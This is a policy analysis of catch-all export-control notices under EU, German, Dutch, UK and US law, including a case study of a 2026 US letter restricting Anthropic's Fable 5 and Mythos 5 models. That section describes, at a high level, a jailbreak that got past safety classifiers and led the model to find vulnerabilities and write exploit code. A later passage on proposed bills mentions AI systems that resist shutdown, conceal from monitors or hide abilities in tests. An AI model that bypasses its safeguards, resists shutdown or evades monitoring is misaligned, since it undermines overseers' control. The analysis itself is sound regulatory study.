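Article 5 extends the catch-all system to equipment for covertly monitoring people through their data and communications. An exporter of unlisted cyber-surveillance items needs an authorization once the authority tells it that the items are or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. An exporter that is aware of such a use "according to its due diligence findings" must report it to the authority. Nine member states, plus Flanders and Wallonia, have added a requirement that applies when the exporter suspects such a use.

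In 2024, authorities received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, 233 of them for systems that intercept telecommunications. They issued 293 authorizations and 13 refusals, according to the European Commission's annual report on export controls, *Verslag van de Commissie aan het Europees Parlement en de Raad* (2026). These figures combine listed and unlisted items, so they do not show how many applications followed a notice.

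The two sets of clauses do not fully match, because Article 12(6)(c) refers only to the uses in Article 4(1), which do not include repression. Under that clause alone, an exporter informed that a listed surveillance product may be used for repression could still use a national general authorization. A member state can prevent this by writing its own conditions into the authorization. It would be safer to define the dangerous uses once and have every clause refer to that definition.

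Goods merely passing through the EU need no transit authorization by default, but under Article 7(1) an authority may prohibit their transit if listed items are or may be intended for one of the Article 4(1) uses. Article 7(2) allows the authority, before deciding on a prohibition, to require authorization "in individual cases" for the specific transit. The authority can impose this requirement on the party that holds the contract and controls the shipment. If that party is outside the EU, the authority can impose it on whoever filed the customs declaration, the carrier, or the traveler carrying the item in their baggage.

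An order under Article 7(2) interrupts something already under way, as does a notice to a developer whose run has started. The order lets the authority examine the case without first committing to a ban. The list of alternative addressees could also be useful, because the authority may find it much easier to serve a notice on the operator of a domestic data center than on a foreign developer renting chips there.

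The Regulation's preamble is more specific than its articles about what an authority should know before it stops a transit. It refers to "reasonable grounds for suspecting" a military or weapons use and allows those grounds to come from intelligence, but it has no similar explanation for a notice to an exporter. "May be intended" could cover anything from a well-documented procurement network to a single unconfirmed tip, so a developer under the same wording would have little idea what evidence it had to answer.

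### How member states share notices and avoid undercutting one another

Unequal treatment of competitors, as with Cadence and Synopsys, is harder to avoid in the EU because different national authorities may regulate the companies. The Regulation addresses this mainly by requiring the authorities to share information.

Under Article 4(4), a member state that imposes an authorization requirement on unlisted items must immediately tell its own customs service. It must also give the other member states and the Commission relevant information, in particular about the items and end-users, but may withhold it if the nature of the transaction or the sensitivity of the information makes sharing inappropriate. The exception is understandable, since intelligence leads would otherwise go to 26 other governments, but the most serious cases are also the most likely to fall under it.

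| Article | What one member state does | Time limit for the response | Does it bind the other state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(4) and 4(5) | Shares a requirement for unlisted items | None | No, it must only give the information "due consideration" |
| 5(4) and 5(5) | Shares a requirement for surveillance items | 30 working days, with an extension of up to 30 more | No, but it must review the information |
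| 14(2) | Asks another state to refuse or withdraw an authorization | Consultations end within 10 working days | No |
| 16(5) | Consults a state that refused an essentially identical transaction | 10 working days, with an extension of up to 30 more | No, but it must explain a decision to go ahead |

Under Article 14(2), a member state that thinks an export from another member state might harm its essential security interests can ask that state to refuse an authorization, or to annul, suspend, modify or revoke an existing one. The state that receives the request must start consultations immediately, but it can still grant the authorization if it notifies the Commission and the other member states.

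Article 16 requires a competent authority to notify the others when it refuses, revokes or suspends an authorization. Before granting an authorization, an authority must check whether another has refused an "essentially identical transaction", meaning essentially the same item for the same end-user or consignee. If so, it must consult the authority that refused. That authority has 10 working days to confirm that the transactions match, and if it does not reply, the Regulation treats them as different. Articles 4(6) and 5(8) extend these duties to unlisted items.

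The authority must also review each refusal within three years, and every three years after that, and revoke, amend or renew it. At the third review it must explain why it is keeping the refusal.

This system protects refusals better than notices. If an exporter receives a notice and never applies, no application is refused, so the next authority may find nothing in the database to consult anyone about. The Article 4(4) duty to share the notice itself has an exception and sets no deadline for a response. Consultation under Article 16(5) starts only when an authority is deciding on an authorization, so it does not happen when a competitor's unlisted goods need no authorization.

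Article 5(6) is one of two provisions that can turn concern in one country into a requirement elsewhere. If all member states notify each other and the Commission that essentially identical surveillance exports should need an authorization, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations. The member states must review the published information at least once a year. This procedure makes information from private notices public, but a single government that disagrees can prevent publication.

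Under Article 10, an authority can act on a national control list that only one other member state has published. If it informs its own exporter that items on that list may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights, the exporter needs an authorization even though its own country never listed them.

The deadlines suit shipments better than computation. Thirty working days is six weeks, so the example run of 30 days would be over before the other states had finished reviewing the first state's information. Even 10 working days, or two calendar weeks, would consume nearly half of it. An international moratorium would have to share notices within hours or days, and it would need to do so early, because a developer that receives a notice in one country might be able to move the run to rented chips in another. (Moving a saved checkpoint is a good deal easier than moving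 a chemical plant.)

### Who sends the notice in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK

In Germany, BAFA, the Federal Office of Economics and Export Control, sends the notices and also issues the general licenses. Its *General License No. 13 (FAG) for the export of certain dual-use items*, in an edition valid until March 2025, covers certain groups of low-risk cases but is not valid for an exporter that BAFA has informed of an Article 4(1) use of the goods. The exclusion therefore appears in both the license and the EU Regulation behind it. Germany also has a separate power to issue individual orders, which has a six-month limit.

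In the Netherlands, the customs service's import and export office, the CDIU, issues licenses under the policy supervision of the foreign ministry, which decides politically sensitive cases itself. A decree in the Staatsblad (2021), the Dutch official gazette, provides for the minister to inform brokers, who arrange sales between foreign countries, of a suspected military use. Once informed, a broker needs a license for the deal.

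Dutch officials call a notice about unlisted goods a "catch-all decision". The foreign ministry's annual report, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, explains that the decision imposes a license requirement on one specific item going to one specific destination. The report stresses that this is not a ban, and the government can still grant the license if, for example, safeguards reduce the risk of misuse. This is more favorable to exporters than the presumption of denial in section 744.22 of the US rules.

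The ministry's summary of the evidence needed requires information that exported goods "will" be used for a listed purpose, but only that goods in transit "could" be. The Regulation uses "are or may be intended" for both, so the difference is probably loose drafting. If officials did apply the "will" standard to exports, Dutch exporters would be better protected than the Regulation requires.

Dutch exporters can also submit a trial application, called a *sondage*, before they have finished or even started contract negotiations. A favorable answer gives them no legal right to a license, but it shows how the government is likely to decide if circumstances stay the same. A developer could use a similar procedure before reserving thousands of chips.

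When the concern is about a whole destination, the Netherlands changes or withdraws the general license itself instead of notifying individual exporters. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a record of questions from the lower house of parliament, concerns an April 2025 letter in which the government announced that it was withdrawing one general license, NL002, and excluding Israel as a destination from two others. This affected every exporter that relied on those licenses for Israel, whatever it was selling and to whom. Individual notices would have been less practical, because the government would have had to find and inform each exporter separately.

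UK law depends on where the exporter is. Great Britain kept an amended copy of the EU's previous regulation, *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009). Under the amended Article 4, the Secretary of State informs the exporter, and an exporter aware of a dangerous use must notify the Secretary of State. Britain removed the paragraph on informing other member states, which no longer made sense after Brexit. The UK's class authorizations, called open general export licenses, usually exclude goods once the government has informed the exporter of a suspected weapons use, so the result is close to that of Article 12(6)(c).

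The current EU Regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, according to *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a notice to exporters from the UK's export licensing office, the Export Control Joint Unit. The same office handles licence applications from Northern Ireland, so the UK government may send notices to a company in Belfast and one in Birmingham under different laws. British officials can consult EU refusals of essentially identical transactions through a secure system that the Commission built for trade involving Northern Ireland.

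### How often authorities use catch-all powers

In 2024, the European Commission counted 133,470 authorizations and notifications for dual-use trade. Union general authorizations accounted for 89,388 of them and national general authorizations for 23,406, together about 85 percent. Another 18,549 were individual authorizations. These counts rely partly on voluntary reporting that does not cover all 27 member states, so the true share of general authorizations may be different.

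By value, however, Union general authorizations covered about €9 billion of the €77.6 billion in authorized trade, compared with €24 billion for individual authorizations and €36.5 billion for global ones. Member states reported 487 refusals, worth €0.2 billion. Individual authorizations for "other/non-listed" products came to €3.2 billion, but this category is too broad to measure catch-all controls.

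The Dutch figures are more direct. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken reports that the Netherlands granted five catch-all licenses in 2024, worth about €7 million, and refused none. They made up 0.6 percent of the 855 dual-use licenses it granted and about 0.02 percent of their value. If the Netherlands is at all typical, authorities rarely use this power, and most holders of general authorizations can plan without expecting a notice.

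The figures do not show that a notice almost always ends in a license, because they count licenses and would omit any company that dropped the sale on receiving its notice. Zero refusals could mean that the authority and the exporters found acceptable safeguards every time, or that exporters with weak cases never applied. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the number of notices with the number of applications that followed.

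The Commission may be able to collect one during its overall evaluation of the Regulation. It launched the evaluation in June 2026 and planned to consult companies, researchers and national authorities from July, according to its *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

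## The June 2026 is-informed letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company could give any foreign person, anywhere, access to its two newest AI models. The letter was broader than most catch-all notices, which concern one product and a short list of worrying buyers or countries. The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Within hours, both models were offline for all users, including Americans, and the public one stayed offline for almost three weeks.

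### Release, bypass and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's response when a request or an answer looks dangerous.

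Users can sometimes word a request in an unusual way to get an answer that classifiers should have blocked, which is called a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

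Accounts differ on what happened between that finding and the letter. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government, which then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability in Fable or pull the model, and Anthropic refused. But Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. Both sides' accounts could be true if the approval came before officials knew of Amazon's finding.

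Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the main sentence, which required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied "until further notice".

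Lutnick defined the restricted acts broadly. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. US law calls the last of these a "deemed export" because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could apply for licenses through BIS's usual online portal, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for doing any of these things without a license.

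The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. Foreign users who lost access included the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was evaluating the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company said it could not separate out foreign users "on short notice". A delay of even a few days might therefore have kept some American customers online.

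### Two weeks of talks and two more decisions

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday, June 14, supporting Anthropic and asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The next day the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, joined them.

It was unclear what would satisfy the government. If it was worried about Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic could fix its classifiers. But the official who spoke to Axios on the first day said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks, and Anthropic could do little about that.

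On the afternoon of Friday, June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes its terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for these partners, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

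Fable 5 remained under the original restriction, so the version with fewer safeguards became available again first. This makes some sense because the government could vet a hundred named institutions but not hundreds of millions of anonymous users.

Four days later, on June 30, Lutnick rescinded the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Officials have not said which of these steps, if any, led to the decision.

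The episode ended without a license. Lutnick first exempted named partners from the requirement and then removed it. The presumption of denial in section 744.22 may be part of the reason no license was issued, since a negotiated letter avoids it. But the first is-informed letter on an AI model therefore gives the next developer no example of an individual review with an application, criteria and a decision.

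### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two powers. The first was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, the notice clause on foreign military intelligence. The second was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of ECRA that lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

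He may have wanted both because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Section 744.22(b) plainly allows a letter to one company, but it concerns the military intelligence services of listed countries. The emerging-technology provision concerns the technology itself, which suits a worldwide control better, but it has its own procedure.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Both powers require an export, a reexport or a transfer, and the most far-reaching objection to the letter is that ordinary use of a model is none of these. A customer types a prompt and receives a reply over the internet, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

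Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. The bill is some evidence that BIS doesn't already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

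For foreigners inside the United States, the department also had to show a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it could. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

The government would probably reply that enough access to a model amounts to obtaining the technology, because a developer can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories use it to extract capabilities from its models. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code (the version a computer runs). Engineers can do this with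 effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If handing over object code is not a release despite that possibility, a chat session should not count as one just because distillation is possible.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government, based on the model's outputs. The EAR's definition of "technology" covers information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If some equipment or software for cyberattacks is on the control list, a reply that tells a foreign user how to build or operate it might be controlled technology. This argument avoids the problem that the weights stay in the country, because the reply leaves it.

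But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not say which controlled items their outputs would help anyone develop. Most replies from Fable 5 are unrelated to cyberattacks. To justify blocking all of them, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which is a question of fact.

### A worldwide order under a clause about listed countries

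The second objection is that the letter applied outside the countries listed in section 744.22. It covered a software developer in Toronto and a British government laboratory. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

The best defense rests on the word "diversion". A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name, and it can work through a company or individual in a country that raises no concern. An order limited to customers in the listed countries would therefore have been easy to get around. The government had a concern of this kind. Semafor reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

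This supports a wide order, at least for a few days while officials work out where the risk lies. It doesn't explain why the order had to include allied governments, or the foreign staff Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the staff two weeks later, which suggests he could have done so at the start.

The emerging-technology power is not limited to listed countries, but the objection here is procedural. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process that, they wrote, section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as subject to control. The department had at most three days between the models' release and its letter to Anthropic, which left no time for public notice about these models.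 Unless an earlier process covered them, or an interim control can come before the process, this ground looks weaker than section 744.22(b).

### The case for the letter

Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless" but finds its legal framework "facially plausible". The factual case is stronger than the legal one, and much of it comes from Anthropic. The company writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and that this makes it attractive to attackers. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so if those safeguards failed badly, anyone with an account would have something close to Mythos 5. Mayer Brown accepts that, given these reported abilities, the public record contains a factual basis for the finding of an unacceptable risk related to foreign military intelligence.

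The loose "unacceptable risk" test also favors the government, because officials did not have to prove that a foreign service had used the model or was about to. They knew the new model had unusual offensive abilities, and they had a credible report that someone had bypassed its safeguards within days of release. By their account, the developer had also declined a request to address the problem voluntarily. The model would have remained available while officials waited for a published rule. The restriction was also short. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass stressed that officials had reached the partial release in just two weeks.

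### What is known of the evidence

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known.

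The company's June 30 account is more detailed and slightly less flattering, since it acknowledges the exploit code. It also describes how Anthropic checked the finding by giving the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models.

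Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for a rival or a government laboratory to check. It also bears directly on the legal test, because if a Chinese model can produce the same exploit, keeping that exploit from Chinese military intelligence is a poor reason to restrict Fable 5.

The government's better argument is that someone who gets past the classifiers on an easy task may find a way past them on a dangerous one. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's jailbreak only got past the classifiers on requests within that margin. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company says narrow jailbreaks exist for every model in the industry.

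That last point is hard for the department to answer. If a narrow jailbreak is enough to make a risk unacceptable, the department had grounds to write to every leading developer, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that officials were targeting Anthropic, which was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. A more innocent explanation is that Fable 5 was the most powerful model on public sale, so a worse jailbreak of it could do the most harm. Officials have not made that argument in any detail.

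At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, about the evidence behind the letter. She raised a press report that Amazon's chief executive had taken concerns about the models to the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, which tests AI models.

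Kessler's answer does not rule out that Amazon's call mattered, since the call could have prompted an evaluation. The answer also leaves open how much testing CAISI did between Amazon's report and the letter, though CAISI had an arrangement with Anthropic to test models before release and may have known this one well. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the office that Kessler cited came to think highly of the safeguards whose bypass had led to the letter, possibly because it knew less about them on June 12.

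Kessler also said that an is-informed letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Commerce Department could therefore impose the requirement on its own, although the other three departments would also have reviewed any license application from Anthropic.

### Twelve questions from Congress

The June 18 letter to Lutnick came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. Their 12 questions are a good test for any individual notice because they cover what a recipient would need to comply with it, fix the problem or challenge it. The table groups the main questions and compares them with what officials have said in public.

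| What the members asked | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which legal powers did the department use? | Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) |
| Did it follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technology? | Kessler said that there was no interagency review and that none was required |
| What facts supported the finding of unacceptable risk? | Officials described a jailbreak and said that the government had made its own evaluation |
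| Who tested the models, and what did they find? | Kessler pointed to CAISI but gave no results |
| Do unrestricted models have the same capability, and has the department tested them by the same standard? | None from the department; Anthropic published its own comparison |
| Did the developer get the facts and a chance to fix the problem first? | Officials say that Anthropic refused a request to pause or fix the model |
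| What would end the requirement, and who decides? | No criteria; Lutnick signed the decisions |
| Will other developers receive such letters, or will there be a general rule? | Kessler expects more rules but gave no timetable |

The members asked for a reply by June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter. The department does not appear to have published a reply. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because the members had offered to hear the sensitive parts in a classified session.

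Answers to the questions about standards for other developers would have been the most useful, but those questions remain open. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, without any public sign of an is-informed letter. In early August the administration completed a voluntary framework for such releases but declined to make it public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Lawmakers in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that month that they still had "serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect". A nonprofit later sued for information about how the government reviews these models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

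### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

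According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond three statutes: ECRA, the emergency-powers law behind most US sanctions, and the general law on how agencies must act. It also argued that the model and its replies were "informational materials", which the emergency-powers law protects from restriction. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

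The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Because Legion dropped the case, the court never ruled on that question or on the dispute over remote access. A challenge to a notice that stops a 30-day training run could easily end without a ruling too, because the run, the notice or the developer's money may be gone before a judge reaches the merits.

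### How far the precedent extends to training

The letter concerned who could use a finished model. It did not stop Anthropic from training another one, and export law would be a poor tool for preventing that, because a company that trains a model in the United States with American staff and sends nothing abroad exports nothing. A letter of this kind could still slow a training run by barring foreign employees from working with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this might exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem that worries the government.

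Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had needed no license before June 12, so the letter created a new requirement, as BIS did with the ethane exporters. A regulator in the example regime, by contrast, would only be withdrawing a permission, and would not have to argue, as Lutnick did, that an old word like "export" covers a new activity.

The practical difficulty of obeying a partial order does apply to training. According to Tech Policy Press, export powers were developed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas an online model is continuously available. On a Friday evening, Anthropic could not identify which of its users were foreign, so a restriction on foreigners led it to shut off access for everyone. A training run is also continuous. If a regulator told a developer to continue a run without, say, the data on toxins, and the developer had no quick way to exclude that data, it would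 have to stop the whole run.

The letter already serves as a warning to other AI companies, however a court might have ruled on it. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, since the June executive order on testing models before release is voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't come forward.

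## Writing a power that reaches a training run

Under current export law, BIS would need to find a foreign connection to a training run before sending the American developer a review notice. The developer might employ foreign engineers, train the model for a foreign customer or help a foreign weapons program. Only the last has much to do with how dangerous the model will be, and a purely domestic developer can avoid all of them, so a moratorium needs a legal power that covers training directly.

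### What export law can reach

Foreign staff are the easiest to restrict, since a letter could bar them from working with the weights, as the letter to Anthropic did. But the developer could move those engineers to other work and continue the training run, and BIS would have no power to examine it.

BIS came closer to controlling models themselves in January 2025, when it published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). The threshold was 10^26 operations. Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the rule would have applied only when weights left the country or reached a foreigner, so a developer could still have trained a model of any size and kept it in the United States.

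A foreign company can also rent chips in an American data center and train its model over the internet. BIS's old opinions on cloud computing suggest this is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change that, but only for foreign customers.

The most promising legal basis is section 744.6, which covers support by US persons. An aggressive official could argue that training a model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry "could involve" support for chemical weapons. The argument is weak if nobody has asked for a weapon, and a developer of medical models normally has no weapons program or intelligence service as a client.

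In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS explained how these rules apply to training AI models on advanced chips. It was worried that models trained for companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo might serve a weapons program or military intelligence. An exporter may need a license to sell chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will train such a model for such a company. A data center that already has the chips may need a license before using them for that work. An American who helps with the training, for instance by fixing the customer's software, may also need one.

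BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the statement. Withdrawing it would change little, because it only explains existing sections of Part 744 and created no new license requirement. For the same reason, the statement doesn't fill the gap. Its scenarios involve a customer from an embargoed country and a weapons or intelligence use, and the example run has neither.

The United States came closest to supervising domestic training in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report on runs above 10^26 operations. His order did not let the government stop a run or require a license for one, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

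### Two permit systems that already have the clause

The US Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants from a pipe or ditch without a permit, and one general permit can cover thousands of similar dischargers. Under 40 CFR 122.28(b)(3), a clause with no counterpart in export law, the permitting authority may require any of these dischargers to apply for an individual permit, and any interested person may petition the authority to do so.

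The rule lists cases that may justify this step. The discharger may have broken the general permit's conditions. Circumstances may have changed so that the general permit no longer controls the discharge properly, or better technology for reducing the pollution may have become available. The authority may also find that the discharge is a significant contributor of pollutants, given its size, location and contents. Other grounds concern new standards or plans that apply to the discharger. The list is not exhaustive, and most of the cases can apply to a discharger that has done nothing wrong.

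The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must give written notice when it requires a discharger covered by one of its general permits to apply for an individual permit. The notice gives brief reasons, encloses an application form and sets a deadline for applying. The general permit still covers the discharger until the individual permit takes effect. Under the dredge-and-fill rule for state permits, by contrast, general permit coverage ends when the discharger is notified.

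The Army Corps of Engineers has a similar power over its nationwide permits, under 33 CFR Part 330. A district engineer, the officer in charge of one of the Corps's regional offices, may modify, suspend or revoke the authorization of a specific activity over concerns about the environment or any other public interest factor. If a proposed activity would have more than minimal adverse effects, alone or together with others, the engineer must either add conditions that reduce the harm or tell the applicant to seek another permit.

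When deciding whether to step in on an authorized project, the engineer considers changes in circumstances, new objections, the permit holder's record of compliance, and how far the decision would upset plans and investments the holder made in reliance on the permit. The last factor is worth copying for AI. Ordering a review on day 1 of a 30-day run costs the developer much less than ordering it on day 25, and an authority that had the relevant facts on day 1 should have to explain why it waited.

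The Corps's procedure is also more flexible than EPA's. Where practicable, the engineer starts with an informal conversation, and the holder may supply facts that settle the concern or agree to new conditions. The engineer can suspend the authorization during these talks. If the talks fail, the engineer can issue a written suspension ordering the work to stop, and the holder has 10 days to ask for a meeting. Afterward the engineer reinstates, modifies or revokes the authorization, and when revoking it can instruct the holder to apply for an individual permit.

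A discharge usually does its harm while it is happening, in amounts that the authority can measure, whereas most of the danger from a training run lies in the finished model. Under EPA's approach, the example run would finish long before the review did, so the authority would be deciding whether to license a run that was already over. The Corps's power to suspend first fits better, provided that the authority doesn't have to use it every time.

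### What the 2026 proposals could reach

No bill before Congress contains a review notice for training, but several would let the government stop or restrict an AI model. Their wording shows how easily such a power can fail to cover a training run in progress.

The US government currently intervenes when a model is released. The Center for American Progress recounts that after the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in June, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The model had finished its main training long before then.

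Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the country's civilian cybersecurity agency, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so a developer's discovery that its model hid abilities in a safety test would not be grounds for an order, even though that is one of the best times to intervene.

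The bill also applies only to a company that offers the system to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model has earned nothing, so the bill does not cover it. The actions Lieu and Moran list (stopping the system from answering, cutting off users, shutting it down) confirm that they wrote a power over deployed systems.

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it the same day. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong essay, points out that this was only seven weeks after a discussion draft. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor. Under section 8 of the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents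 an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The definitions leave doubt about whether this power reaches a training run in progress. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and the Secretary becomes alarmed when it is a quarter complete. The model has used only 5 × 10^25 operations, so on a literal reading it is not yet a frontier model and the Secretary must wait. A court might read the definition more broadly, because a "frontier developer" includes a company that has "initiated the training of" such a model. But the drafters could have avoided this problem by adding a few words about planned compute.

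The word "development" is also undefined. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong essay, takes it to mean training, which is the natural reading. A developer's lawyer would reply that other parts of the bill list "development" and "training" side by side, as if they were different things. A moratorium statute should use the word "training".

The FRONTIER Act handles small training runs that build on large models better than the example regime does. It counts the operations in the original run together with those in any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the Act by calling the last stage a separate run.

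The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. Only the risk, not the harm, must be present or impending, so the Secretary could arguably act on a model months before it was likely to hurt anyone. But the Secretary must find a catastrophic risk before making a final order, and an authority often can't make that finding until it has examined the model more closely.

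Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Act's licensing system would apply only when a model is released, after the main training.

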